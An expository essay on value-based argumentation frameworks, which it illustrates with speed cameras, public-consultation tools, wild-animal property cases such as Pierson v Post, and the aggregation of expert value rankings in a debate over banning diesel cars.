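| Cameras, for compliance | Drivers may not slow down | Freedom objection; both arguments for education |
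| Cameras, for the budget | Drivers may slow down | Freedom objection |
| Education, for life | none | Budget objection; the life and compliance arguments for cameras |
| Education, for compliance | Drivers may not slow down | Budget objection; the life and compliance arguments for cameras |
| Freedom objection to cameras | none | none |
| Budget objection to education | none | none |

The government can take only one action, so arguments for cameras and arguments for education generally attack each other. The freedom and budget objections attack arguments that do not attack them back.

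The factual objections come first. Atkinson and colleagues suggest looking at pilot studies, the experience of other countries, and statistics on how many fatal accidents involve speeding. They then simply assume that drivers will slow down and that this will save lives. The first assumption contains two predictions, one about cameras and one about education, and a pilot study of cameras would be evidence for only the first.

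Under both assumptions, the argument that cameras will help the budget fails, because it depends on drivers continuing to speed. Four arguments for action remain, two for cameras and two for education, along with the freedom and budget objections.

### What each ranking recommends

Nothing attacks the two objections, so every audience accepts them, but whether they defeat anything depends on how the audience ranks the values. Cameras survive if the audience ranks life or compliance above freedom, and education survives if it ranks either of them above the budget.

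| Ranking, highest first | Published verdict | Verdict by the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | Cameras | Cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | Nothing | Nothing |
| Freedom, budget, life, compliance | Education | Nothing |
| Freedom, life, budget, compliance | not given | Education |
| Life first, the others in any order | Education, by a tie-break | Tie between cameras and education |

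The published verdict in the third row is wrong in both the 2011 paper and the 2021 survey. An audience that ranks the budget above life cannot choose to educate drivers, because the budget objection defeats the argument that education will save lives. Compliance ranks even lower, so arguments based on it can't defend education either. The third ranking differs from the second only in the order of freedom and budget, which makes no difference here because no argument based on either value attacks one based on the other. An audience must rank life above the budget to choose education, as in the fourth row.

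The four values have 24 possible rankings. In the twelve with life or compliance first, cameras and education tie. In the four with freedom first and life or compliance second, the verdict is education. In the four with the budget first and life or compliance second, it is cameras. In the last four, freedom and the budget are the top two values, and the government does nothing.

Atkinson and colleagues rank the budget above life in their main example because they treat it as a hard constraint. But a department can be legally barred from overspending without valuing money more than lives. Recording education as impossible would be more accurate, and a critic could challenge that factual claim by finding the money. The audience could then rank life first and still choose cameras. Under the current ranking, any overspend outweighs any number of deaths. The same problem arises with the public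 limits on nuclear risk.

Ties arise because the life argument for cameras and the life argument for education attack each other and, as with the two patients and one ventilator, no ranking of values can decide between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would break the tie in favour of education, because the government would then override the budget objection instead of the freedom objection. This makes sense if extra money is available, because education would then stay within budget. Otherwise, the audience has to decide which objection it would rather override, and one that ranks the budget above freedom should choose cameras.

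A similar tie-break works better in an example from *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, by Walton, Atkinson and colleagues. A town meeting considers no-fault car insurance, which might make premiums affordable but would be unfair to good drivers, who would pay for bad ones. Someone suggests encouraging competition between insurers instead, which would also lower premiums but avoids the fairness objection. Walton and colleagues conclude that the meeting should choose competition. Nobody has to rank affordability against fairness unless someone raises a new objection to competition.

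Changing the facts can change the verdict, just as changing the ranking can. One audience ranks the budget first, then life, freedom and compliance. If drivers slow down but no lives are saved, only compliance supports the cameras. Freedom outranks compliance, so the government does nothing. If drivers ignore the cameras, the verdict is again to install them, this time because of the revenue from fines. A critic might suspect that ministers were counting on the fines all along. Atkinson and colleagues leave such attacks out of the framework because they challenge the government's justification, not the action.

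### Asking the public

The template was also meant for public consultations. An early program called PARMA let two people debate by choosing from 25 kinds of move. Its designers found that users needed to know the theory behind it, and that an uncooperative player could stall a discussion. They therefore built PARMENIDES (Persuasive Argument in Democracies), a website that hides the theory and leads each visitor through a fixed series of questions about a policy.

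The version that Atkinson and colleagues describe has six pages. On the first page of the speed camera example, visitors say whether the number of fatal accidents is a cause for concern. On the next four, they say whether the description of the current situation is right, whether the values are worth promoting, whether the goals would promote them, and whether the actions would have the claimed effects. On the last page, they can suggest a different action. Atkinson and colleagues treat a preference for another action as a sign of a different ranking of values, but it is only weak evidence of what that ranking is. Someone who chooses education might put freedom first and life second, or might put life first and have broken the tie in favour of education.

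The main advantage over a petition is that people can object to one step of an argument without rejecting all of it. Walton and colleagues illustrate this with a plan for a supermarket in the imaginary town of Smalltown. Mr A, who loves wildlife, would probably deny that the town has wasteland suitable for building. Mr B, who owns a corner shop and fears for his profits, would probably deny that the town lacks adequate shops. A petition against the supermarket would record only that both men oppose it.

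Walton and colleagues say the answers help separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, but their example shows how difficult that is. Both men tick a box to dispute the current circumstances, although one is worried about animals and the other about money. Walton and colleagues suggest that if many people took Mr A's view, officials could publish a list of suitable plots. Mr A would be no happier, because the list would not cover what happens to the animals.

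PARMENIDES counts how many people accept each step of an argument and uses an argumentation framework to work out which lines of reasoning the majority accepts. Counting step by step can hide a lack of support for the policy as a whole. If three people each reject a different step of a three-step argument, two of the three accept each step, but nobody accepts the whole argument.

The Structured Consultation Tool, a later program from the EU-funded IMPACT project, lets people propose their own policies as well as criticise the government's. It uses the critical questions to generate objections to their proposals automatically.

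The evidence that either tool improves consultation is thin. Walton and colleagues had tried PARMENIDES on debates about the invasion of Iraq, fox hunting and speed cameras, but were still looking into field trials. In their survey, Atkinson and Bench-Capon call value-based argumentation effective in this area but give no trial results for either tool, so the survey offers no evidence on whether the public find the questions clear or whether officials would act on the answers.

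### When an audience accepts both sides of a conflict

An audience that ranks life above freedom accepts both the argument for cameras and the freedom objection. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, consider this a serious fault. They hold that accepted arguments should together represent a coherent point of view, and that deleting a failed attack removes the only record that two arguments conflict. They show that the problem arises with one-way attacks. When two arguments attack each other, deleting one attack leaves the other in place, so the audience still can't accept both.

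In *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic give the example of a man who wants to buy a violin. An expert says that it is a Stradivari and therefore expensive. The man's three-year-old son says that it isn't a Stradivari. The son's argument attacks the expert's, but the expert's is stronger, so the attack fails. Nothing now attacks either argument, so the man accepts both and believes that the violin is a Stradivari and that it is not.

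The same thing can happen to someone reasoning alone from inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a shopper believes that a shop is open, that its lights are off, and that an open shop always has its lights on. The second and third beliefs imply that the shop is closed, which attacks the first belief. If the shopper is surest of the first belief, the attack fails, and the shopper accepts both that the shop is open and that it is closed.

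Amgoud and Vesic solve this problem by considering only sets of arguments that don't attack each other, and using preferences to compare those sets. In one version, set A beats set B if every argument found only in B is weaker than, or successfully attacked by, some argument found only in A. The set containing only the expert's argument beats the set containing only the son's, so the man accepts only the expert's argument.

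This, like their simpler rule of reversing failed attacks, would make an audience that puts life above freedom reject the freedom objection to cameras. Atkinson and Bench-Capon again reply that an unrefuted objection should stay on record. Atkinson and colleagues call such objections "ineffective" and add that a policy is particularly vulnerable at these points, so a minister who defends the cameras should expect opponents to raise privacy again.

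The reply is convincing for objections like this one if people read them as reasons against a proposal rather than as decisions to reject it. An audience can accept "Cameras intrude on privacy, which is a reason against them" and still install cameras, which it could not consistently do if it accepted "Do not install cameras". A framework can keep this distinction clear by storing the original attacks alongside the successful ones. An accepted argument that attacks another accepted argument is an objection that the audience has overridden.

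The reply does not help with rival claims of fact, such as those about the violin. "Expert" and "child" are not values, meaning goods that someone might promote, and a value-based framework would label both arguments "fact". The son's attack would then succeed and he would win the argument, which is worse. The modeller needs to add another factual argument, that a three-year-old can't recognise a Stradivari, and let it defeat the son's.

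Arguments for rival actions need to attack each other, but in the speed-camera model Atkinson and colleagues list no attack between the budget argument for cameras and the arguments for education. Suppose an audience expects drivers to keep speeding and ranks life first, then the budget, freedom and compliance. It accepts both cameras, for the fines, and education, to save lives, although the model allows the government only one action. A real government might do both and use the fines to pay for the education, but then the model should include that as a fourth option.

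### Looking inside an argument

Henry Prakken, who works on computer models of legal argument, worries instead that a framework that shows each argument only as a point cannot represent how its steps depend on one another. Most arguments have several steps, and an objection to an early step also threatens everything built on it. *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks* (Prakken, 2013) gives the example of a patient injured during an appendix operation. One argument concludes that the doctor owes compensation, because such operations are generally not risky and an injury in an operation that isn't risky counts as negligence. But operations are generally risky for patients with bad circulation, and two medical tests disagree about whether this patient has it.

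Prakken counts every step separately and finds ten arguments and seven attacks in a case that seems to contain three arguments. The claim that the operation was risky directly attacks only the claim that it was not. It also threatens the conclusions about negligence and compensation, because both depend on the operation not being risky. The diagram shows these threats as further attacks, so a judge looking at it might try to settle all seven one by one, although only four are direct.

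Values can make this worse. Suppose the circulation problem is real, so the operation was risky. Suppose also that someone labels the conclusion about compensation "care for the injured", and that the audience ranks this value above the value of the claim about risk. The attack on compensation then fails but the attacks on the earlier steps succeed, so the audience concludes both that the doctor must pay for negligence and that there was no negligence.

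Prakken's solution is to build each argument as a tree of steps and apply preferences only where two arguments directly conflict. An audience accepts an argument only if it accepts every step in the argument and rejects every direct attacker that defeats the argument. If the claim that the operation was not risky fails, the claims about negligence and compensation fail too. Prakken reports that he and Sanjay Modgil had already identified similar pitfalls in work that treats arguments as points.

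Prakken accepts the central idea of value-based argumentation and calls it one of Bench-Capon's best. He objects that Bench-Capon first formalised it without any account of what is inside an argument. They later rebuilt it together in a structured form, and Prakken writes that Bench-Capon has come to see the benefits of combining the two approaches. The five-part template partly meets the objection because it shows what an argument contains, but it does not let one argument support a step in another.

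Ranking facts first also prevents some of these errors, as long as the labels are right. In the speed-camera model, the objection that slower driving may not save lives is labelled as factual, so unless someone rebuts it, no audience can override it by caring a great deal about life. An objection to the evidence loses this protection if it is given another label. Suppose a reviewer points out that nobody tested a plant's shutdown system during a power cut, and someone labels this objection "caution". An audience that ranks cheap electricity above caution could then approve the plant without anyone running the test.

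## The fox and the fishing net: arguing about the ranking itself

In the debates about insulin and speed cameras, the ranking of values came from outside the framework, so nobody in them could justify or challenge it. Judges are expected to give reasons for their rankings. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) credits Donald Berman and Carole Hafner with bringing values into computer models of legal reasoning. Berman and Hafner argued in 1993 that when legal rules conflict, a court can choose between them by asking which social purposes they serve. Their examples were old disputes over wild animals, and researchers have used the same cases ever since.

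### The fox

In *Pierson v Post* (1805), New York's Supreme Court of Judicature had to decide who owned a dead fox. Lodowick Post was hunting it with hounds across uninhabited land when Pierson, who knew about the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, but the higher court reversed the judgment.

Both sides accepted that a wild animal belongs to whoever first takes possession of it, so the question was what counts as possession. Daniel Tompkins, who wrote the majority opinion, said a hunter could take possession of an animal without touching it, either by mortally wounding it and continuing the pursuit or by trapping it in a net it could not escape. But he wrote that giving hunters a right to any animal they merely chased would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation".

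Henry Brockholst Livingston dissented. He argued that foxes raid farmyards, so the law should encourage people to kill them, and that nobody would keep hounds and ride all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the last moment. He would have given the animal to any hunter with a reasonable prospect of catching it.

Bench-Capon's *Representation of Case Law as an Argumentation Framework* turns the two opinions into arguments. Post claims the fox, Pierson objects that Post never possessed it, and Post replies that his efforts were about to succeed. Tompkins's argument that pursuit is not enough attacks this reply. Tompkins's argument and Livingston's argument that a reasonable prospect is enough attack each other. Dung's model therefore gives two preferred extensions, one for each judge.

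In *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley label Tompkins's argument "clear law" and Livingston's "useful activity". If an audience ranks clear law higher, Livingston's attack fails and Pierson keeps the fox, but if it ranks useful activity higher, Post wins. This labelling makes clarity more decisive than it was in Tompkins's opinion. He relied mainly on earlier legal writers and added that the need for certainty made the court readier to follow them.

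### The fishing net

*Young v Hitchens* (spelled *Hichens* in the law reports) came before an English court in 1844. Young, a commercial fisherman, had drawn a net around a large number of pilchards. According to a case note, a gap of about seven fathoms (13 metres) remained when Hitchens, the defendant, rowed up to it and disturbed the fish, which escaped. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, say instead that Hitchens went through the gap and caught the fish in his own net. In both accounts, Young lost because he had not closed his net and so did not yet possess the fish.

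Bench-Capon and Modgil's model contains further arguments about the two men's livelihoods. The table lists the main ones but leaves out Young's argument that his efforts were about to succeed, because Tompkins's argument about pursuit defeats it for any audience that ranks clear law above useful activity.

| Short name | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Young had a right to the fish | none | none |
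| Possession | Young did not possess the fish | clear law | Claim, Unfairness |
| Livelihood | Young was earning a living and had a right to do so | economic activity | Possession |
| Competition | Hitchens was competing with Young for the same living | economic activity | Livelihood |
| Unfairness | The competition was unfair | economic activity | Competition |
| Restraint | Courts should not regulate competition | restraint by the courts | Unfairness |

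The model places Claim below every value, so it cannot resist any attack, and Young needs some other argument to defeat Possession.

If an audience ranks restraint above economic activity, Restraint defeats Unfairness. Competition then defeats Livelihood, which leaves no argument to defeat Possession, so Hitchens wins. If an audience ranks economic activity first, neither Restraint nor Possession can defeat Unfairness. Unfairness then defeats Competition, which leaves Livelihood undefeated. Livelihood defeats Possession, so Young wins.

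Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a court might one day overturn *Young* by preferring economic activity to restraint, because attitudes to regulating competition swing back and forth. That preference alone would not be enough, given the arguments in the table. An audience that ranks clear law first, economic activity second and restraint last still finds for Hitchens, because Livelihood cannot defeat Possession. Of the six rankings of these three values, only the two with economic activity first favour Young.

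### Inferring a ranking from past decisions

A lawyer preparing a new case can look at how courts ranked values in old ones. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a method for this that he worked out with Giovanni Sartor. The lawyer lists the features of each past case that favoured one side or the other, and the value each feature serves. If a case had features on both sides, the result shows which set of features the court preferred, and therefore which set of values. The lawyer can then apply that preference to a new case with different features, provided they serve the same values.

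*Pierson* suggests that clear law outranks useful activity. *Popov v Hayashi*, a dispute over the ball from a record-breaking home run by Barry Bonds, drew on *Pierson* and other old disputes about animals. Popov got a glove on the ball first, but Hayashi came out of the struggle in the crowd holding it. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that the important similarity between *Pierson* and *Popov* is that both raise the question of how badly the law needs a clear test of possession, not that a ball is like a fox.

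Inferring a ranking of values from an old case depends on why the case was decided as it was. In *Keeble v Hickergill* (1707), Keeble lured ducks to his pond and shot them for sale, until Hickergill maliciously scared them away with gunfire. Keeble won. If he won because he was earning a living, the case suggests that economic activity outranks clear law, which would have helped Young. If he won because the pond was his, it shows only that property rights outrank clear law, which would not have helped Young, because he was fishing in open water. In *Pierson*, Tompkins preferred the explanation based on ownership of the pond.

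*Young* is just as ambiguous. Four of the six rankings produce the actual result, so we cannot tell from the result alone which one the court held. Bench-Capon attributes the decision to the court's limited view of its role, but notes that other analyses, including one he wrote with Sartor, had attributed it to certainty.

When no past case supplies the preference that a lawyer needs, the method allows an "arbitrary" preference, which nothing in the record supports. A program called AGATHA automatically builds explanations of a body of cases. Another, ETHEL, scores them higher for reproducing past decisions and lower for using arbitrary preferences. Bench-Capon and colleagues report accuracy above 90%, comparable with the best technique of the time, but an explanation can reproduce the judges' decisions without capturing their reasons.

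A court can reach a different result without changing its ranking. In *Ghen v Rich* (1881), a Massachusetts court considered a harpooned whale that had washed ashore, where a man named Ellis found and sold it. By local custom, Ellis should have reported the whale and received a fee from the whaler. The court found for the whaler, although he had no more possession of the whale than Young had of the pilchards. In the model, restraint explains this result too, because a court that avoids making law should also respect a custom the whole industry accepts.

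But rankings do change. Livingston asked in 1805, if people change with the times, "why should not laws also undergo an alteration?" Bench-Capon and colleagues give the example of twentieth-century Britain, where changing social values led to changes in how the law treated women. Rankings also differ between places. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that attitudes to the death penalty in the 1970s were very different in Georgia and Minnesota.

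Bench-Capon and Modgil use the American death penalty to show how quickly a court's ranking can shift. In *Furman v Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court effectively struck down capital punishment, with some of the majority appealing to human dignity or equal treatment. Justice Blackmun dissented, saying that he would vote against the penalty as a legislator but that a judge had no business doing so. In 1976, *Gregg v Georgia* effectively restored the penalty. Bench-Capon and Modgil attribute this to a new climate on the court, which may be part of the explanation, but Georgia had also rewritten its law, so the court was judging a different statute.

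### A preference as an argument

Sanjay Modgil extended Dung's model in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009) to let people debate a ranking inside the framework. In the extended model, an argument can attack another argument's attack. Modgil and Bench-Capon explain the idea in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* with two arguments that attack each other. One person argues that London will be dry because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and the other argues that it will be wet because CNN forecasts rain.

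The first speaker adds that the BBC is more trustworthy. This attacks the rain forecast's attack on the sunshine forecast, without contradicting the rain forecast itself. The second speaker replies that, according to statistics, CNN is more accurate, which attacks the sunshine forecast's attack on the rain forecast. The two claims about reliability conflict, so they attack each other. The second speaker then argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This protects the claim about CNN from the claim about the BBC, so the pair should expect rain.

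An extended argumentation framework has three parts, ⟨*Ar*, *att*, *D*⟩. The arguments *Ar* and attacks *att* are the same as in Dung's model. *D* contains the attacks on attacks, each written (*z*, (*x*, *y*)), meaning that *z* attacks the attack from *x* to *y*. If *D* contains both (*z*, (*x*, *y*)) and (*z*′, (*y*, *x*)), then *z* and *z*′ must attack each other, because they represent opposite preferences.

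Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which other arguments someone accepts. Relative to a set *S*, *x* defeats *y* if *x* attacks *y* and no argument in *S* attacks that attack. If *S* defends itself with one of its own attacks, it must also defeat any argument that attacks that attack.

The fox case fits in a small graph. Two arguments are at the bottom, Pursuit ("pursuit is not enough") and Prospect ("a reasonable prospect of capture is enough"), with arrows in both directions showing that they attack each other. Two preferences are above them, Clarity ("clear law matters more than useful activity") and Usefulness ("useful activity matters more than clear law"), which also attack each other. An arrow from Clarity points to the middle of the arrow from Prospect to Pursuit and blocks that attack. Usefulness blocks the attack from Pursuit to Prospect in the same way.

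An argument one level higher represents an audience. For example, "this court puts clear law first" blocks the attack from Usefulness on Clarity. The table shows what happens as the graph grows.

| What the graph contains | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|
| Pursuit and Prospect | {Pursuit} *or* {Prospect} |
| Add Clarity and Usefulness | {Pursuit, Clarity} *or* {Prospect, Usefulness} |
| Add the clear-law audience | {Pursuit, Clarity, clear-law audience} |
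| Add a rival audience that puts useful activity first | {Pursuit, Clarity, clear-law audience} *or* {Prospect, Usefulness, rival audience} |
| Add an unanswered reason against the rival audience | {Pursuit, Clarity, clear-law audience, the reason} |

Adding the preferences is not enough by itself to settle the case. Fixing one audience settles it, but a rival audience reopens it until somebody gives a reason for rejecting one of the two audiences.

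Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to turn a layered graph like this one back into an ordinary Dung framework. They replace each attack from *x* to *y* with a chain in which *x* attacks "*x* is rejected", which attacks "*x* defeats *y*", which attacks *y*. A preference for *y*'s value then attacks "*x* defeats *y*". The new framework has more arguments but gives the same verdicts on the original ones, so people can also use existing methods for Dung's model to debate values.

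### Giving reasons for a ranking

The wild animal cases involve five values, which allow 120 rankings. Bench-Capon and Modgil avoid listing them all by giving a reason for each of four preferences:

- Economic activity outranks useful activity, because economic benefits are tangible and measurable.
- Clear law outranks economic activity, because unclear rules lead to litigation when no specific law protects a right.
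- Property rights outrank clear law, because courts must apply the specific laws that protect property.
- Restraint by the courts comes first, because judges must respect the constitutional limits on their power.

The last reason excludes 96 rankings, and each of the others excludes 60. Together, the four leave only one ranking: restraint, property rights, clear law, economic activity, useful activity. Anyone who dislikes this ranking can point to the step they think is wrong.

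For example, Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine someone objecting that people deserve the same right to the fruits of their labour as to those of their property, so economic activity should outrank clear law. They reply that the law has long given specific protection to property but not to labour, and that judges who extended it to labour would be making law.

If the objection succeeded, five rankings would be consistent with the remaining reasons, although Bench-Capon and Modgil draw only one. Two of the five would still give the fox to Pierson. Post was hunting for pleasure, so a stronger right to earn a living would do little to help his case. All five would leave Young without his fish, because restraint would still rank above economic activity.

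The value labels can be as controversial as the ranking. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, gives the example of Dutch tax relief on mortgage interest. A believer in free markets might oppose the relief because it inflates house prices. But the VVD, which one would expect to agree, long defended it, apparently because it softened high tax rates for people on high incomes. Verheij's system lets people argue about which values matter more and about which values a policy promotes or harms. The disagreement over whether *Young* rests on restraint or certainty is of the second kind.

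### When the reasons conflict

Livingston would not have accepted the reply about judges making law. He thought it would be very hard if a modern court had no right "to establish a rule for ourselves". The argument that courts should put restraint first because judges must not make law assumes what he disputes. If his view of judges and the opposing view attack each other, the framework again has two preferred extensions, which leaves the rankings below them unsettled, and so also the question of who owns the fox.

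A further preference could break this tie, but someone could dispute that preference too. Modgil and Bench-Capon allow another level for arguments about which audience to prefer, and nothing in the model prevents more levels above it. If the number of levels is fixed, no argument at the top level can attack an attack, so two arguments there that attack each other remain tied unless something else defeats one of them. The model can't guarantee that people who disagree about a ranking will agree on a reason that settles it, but sometimes they do, and the model can record their agreement. For example, the two people discussing the weather might agree that statistics beat instinct.

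Some disputes can be settled without choosing a ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon describe a debating game about the ring of three arguments over Carla's insulin, where Hal may take the insulin under either ranking. Hal's defender first claims that life outranks property, and the critic answers that property outranks life. The defender withdraws the claim and argues instead that the duty to replace the insulin defeats the appeal to Carla's ownership. The critic could defeat that duty only by putting life first, which the critic has already refused to do, so the defender wins under the critic's own ranking.

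The fox case can't be decided without ranking the values, because each ranking favours a different side. Courts deal with this by voting, and appeal courts usually have an odd number of judges to avoid ties. A majority can give a ranking legal authority, but Livingston could lose the vote without anyone having refuted his argument.

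## A panel on banning diesel cars: combining several rankings into one

Judges can vote on a case without sharing the same reasons, but a panel that has to publish one set of reasons needs either a single ranking of values or a single list of the attacks that succeed. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) compared these two approaches in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, using a debate about whether cities should ban diesel cars to reduce air pollution. They adapted the example from *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) and put the decision to a panel of three experts.

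The debate has seven arguments and four values. The table gives the attacks as listed in Lisowski's *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2018).

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: The city should ban diesel cars | environment | none |
| B: Artisans deserve protection and can't afford new vehicles | fairness | A |
| C: The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans | fairness | B |
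| D: Electric cars need too many new charging stations | infrastructure | A |
| E: The city can build charging stations | infrastructure | D |
| F: The city cannot afford any extra costs | economy | C, E, G |
| G: Health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it takes | environment | F |

G is partly a claim about how to rank the values. Modgil's extended frameworks would place such a claim on a higher level, but here G is an ordinary argument labelled "environment", so an audience that ranks the economy higher can override it.

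### What each expert decides

| | Ranking, highest first | Accepted arguments | Ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | B, D, F | No |
| Expert 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | A, B, D, F | Yes |
| Expert 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | A, C, E, G | Yes |

Expert 1 puts the economy first, so G cannot defeat F. F then defeats the proposals for subsidies and charging stations, so B and D defeat the ban. Expert 2 also thinks that the city can't afford these proposals, but ranks the environment above both fairness and infrastructure, so neither B nor D defeats the ban. Expert 2 would therefore ban diesel cars without helping the artisans. Expert 3 ranks the environment above the economy, so G defeats F. The city can then pay for subsidies and charging stations, which deal with the objections to the ban.

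Of the 24 possible rankings, 18 lead an audience to accept the ban. An audience rejects it only if it ranks the economy above the environment and puts fairness, infrastructure or both between them. An objection based on a value ranked between them is then strong enough to defeat the ban, and the city can't afford the remedy.

### One verdict from three

Lisowski and colleagues combine the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each value one point for every value an expert ranks below it. The economy gets 7 points (3 + 3 + 1), fairness 5 (1 + 1 + 3), the environment 4 (0 + 2 + 2) and infrastructure 2 (2 + 0 + 0). Fairness therefore comes between the economy and the environment in the combined ranking, and the panel rejects the ban.

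The other approach is to vote on each attack, keeping those that succeed for at least two of the three experts. This lets the experts keep their rankings private. Six attacks remain: B on A, C on B, E on D, and F on C, E and G. The same six succeed under the Borda ranking, so the panel again accepts B, D and F and rejects the ban, even though two of the three experts support it.

| | Does B defeat A? | Does F defeat C? | Ban? |
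|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two experts think hardship for artisans defeats the case for a ban unless the city helps them, and two think the city can't afford to help. Together these views rule out the ban, but only Expert 1 holds both. Researchers who study collective judgement call it a discursive dilemma when the majority's views on the premises contradict its view on the conclusion. Counting support step by step, as PARMENIDES did in public consultations, can produce the same conflict.

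Voting on the conclusions is not obviously better. If the panel votes on each argument separately, majorities accept A, B, D and F, which is Expert 2's position. The city would ban diesel cars and give the artisans nothing. The ban needs Expert 3's vote to pass, but Expert 3 supports it only because the city would pay for subsidies. If subsidies were impossible, C would drop out, B would defeat A for Expert 3, and the ban would lose by two votes to one. The combined ranking's verdict is therefore less perverse than it looks, though that doesn't show that a combined ranking deserves any authority.

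### A preference that should not matter

Suppose Expert 2 ranks infrastructure above fairness instead of below it. No fairness argument attacks an infrastructure argument, or vice versa, so the same attacks succeed for Expert 2 as before. But fairness loses a point and ties with the environment on 4. Lisowski and colleagues use a tie-breaking rule that favours the environment, so the combined ranking becomes economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure. The panel now accepts the ban. A vote on attacks would still reject it, because nobody has changed their mind about any attack.

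An expert who knows how the others will vote can change the result by misreporting their own ranking. Expert 2 wants the ban and could get it by misreporting the order of the bottom two values. If Expert 2 claimed to rank the environment first, then the economy, infrastructure and fairness, the environment would get 5 points and fairness 4, and the ban would pass without needing a tie-break. Experts can also manipulate a vote on attacks. If Expert 2 falsely said that F does not defeat C, the subsidies would survive the vote, and so would the ban.

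Swapping Expert 2's bottom two values also creates a cycle. Experts 1 and 3 rank fairness above the environment, Experts 2 and 3 rank the environment above infrastructure, and Experts 1 and 2 now rank infrastructure above fairness. No single ranking agrees with all three majorities.

The cycle does not affect a vote on attacks in the original debate, because no attack's success there depends on comparing fairness with infrastructure. But suppose that subsidies and charging stations compete for the same money, so that C and E attack each other. The panel would vote that E defeats C, which requires ranking infrastructure above fairness. It would also vote that B defeats A, which requires fairness above the environment, and that D does not defeat A, which requires the environment above infrastructure. No ranking of values can meet all three requirements, so none could justify the panel's list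 of successful attacks.

### What no method can guarantee

Lisowski and colleagues prove that other ways of combining attacks also run into trouble. They show that no method can meet all four of these conditions in every debate:

- **Justifiability:** some ranking of the values would produce the group's list of successful attacks.
- **Unanimity:** an attack that succeeds for every member succeeds for the group.
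- **Independence:** whether an attack succeeds for the group depends only on which members it succeeds for.
- **No dictator:** no one member's list always becomes the group's list.

The proof relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, any rule for combining strict rankings that satisfies unanimity and independence must make one person a dictator.

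The theorem can be applied to a case with three values and one argument for each, where every argument attacks the other two. A strict ranking removes one attack from each pair and leaves the attack by the argument with the higher-ranked value. The surviving attacks therefore determine the whole ranking, so any method for combining such lists of attacks also combines rankings. Justifiability ensures that the result is a ranking and not a cycle, while unanimity and independence for attacks become unanimity and independence for pairs of values. By Arrow's theorem, one member must then be a dictator, which the fourth condition forbids.

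A related proof shows that no fixed voting threshold guarantees justifiability. For example, three arguments with different values might attack one another in a ring. Three people each rank the values so that only one attack stands, a different one for each person. A majority vote then keeps none of the attacks. But no single ranking can block all three, because each value would have to rank above the one before it all the way round the ring. Longer rings with more people cause the same problem for lower thresholds.

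A panel has to give up at least one condition. If it uses majority voting on attacks, it gives up justifiability, and if it uses the Borda rule, it gives up independence. In the diesel example, the group's ranking of fairness against the environment changed even though no expert had changed how they ranked those two values against each other.

The panel could instead adopt the list of its most representative member, which always comes from a ranking. One way to find that member is to count how many attacks each expert's list would have to gain or lose to match each of the other two. The total is six for Expert 1, six for Expert 2 and eight for Expert 3, so Experts 1 and 2 tie as the most representative, but they disagree about the ban.

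Lisowski and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each expert submits a list of successful attacks, a rule fixed in advance selects a ranking that fits each list, and the panel combines those rankings. The result is always justifiable, but Expert 2's list fits both of the rankings above, so the ban depends on which one the rule selects. A list is sure to fit only one strict ranking if every pair of values has at least one attack between its arguments. Fairness and infrastructure are the only pair in the diesel debate without such an attack.

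Some panels avoid these problems. The majorities from the three experts' original rankings formed a consistent ranking, and voting on attacks gave a justifiable result. But that vote still overruled two of the three experts on the ban, so avoiding cycles does not prevent a discursive dilemma.

Disputes with only two values avoid both problems. Two values can be strictly ranked in only two ways, so a panel with an odd number of members always has a majority for one ranking. Everyone in that majority reaches the same verdict, so the combined verdict is also the one most members reach. Three judges who disagreed only about life and property could settle Hal's case this way. Adding fact as a third value would not change the vote as long as all three ranked it first. But a panel weighing lives, privacy and economic benefits already has three values that its members may rank differently.

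### Testing whether values explain a disagreement

Combining rankings makes sense only if the members' disagreement comes from their values. Airiau and colleagues developed a test for this. Each person reports the arguments they know about and the attacks they think succeed. The test checks whether these reports could have come from one shared framework, with the same value labels for everyone but a different ranking for each person.

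If nobody has fixed the shared attacks in advance, the test uses every attack that at least one person reports. Adding others would only make the reports harder to explain. A person "drops" a shared attack if they know both arguments but do not report that the attack succeeds. The test then checks three conditions for each person:

1. Every attack they report is in the shared framework.
2. The attacks they drop do not form a cycle.
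3. If a chain of dropped attacks leads from one argument to another, they do not report a direct attack from the first to the last.

Dropping an attack from *x* to *y* means ranking *y*'s value above *x*'s. Dropped attacks therefore can't form a cycle, because a value would then rank above itself. If a chain of dropped attacks leads from *x* to *z*, then *z*'s value ranks above *x*'s, so any direct attack from *x* to *z* should be dropped too.

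These conditions make the test lenient by allowing every argument to have its own value. They also allow people to leave some values uncompared. Suppose A attacks B and C, B attacks C, and someone drops only A's attack on C. That person must rank C's value above A's and can pass the test only by not comparing B's value with either.

Fixing the value labels makes the test stricter, because a chain can then continue from one argument to any other with the same value. Suppose a councillor accepts every attack in the diesel debate except two. The councillor thinks the city should build charging stations despite the cost, so F does not defeat E, and also thinks a shortage of charging stations is no reason to keep diesel cars, so D does not defeat A.

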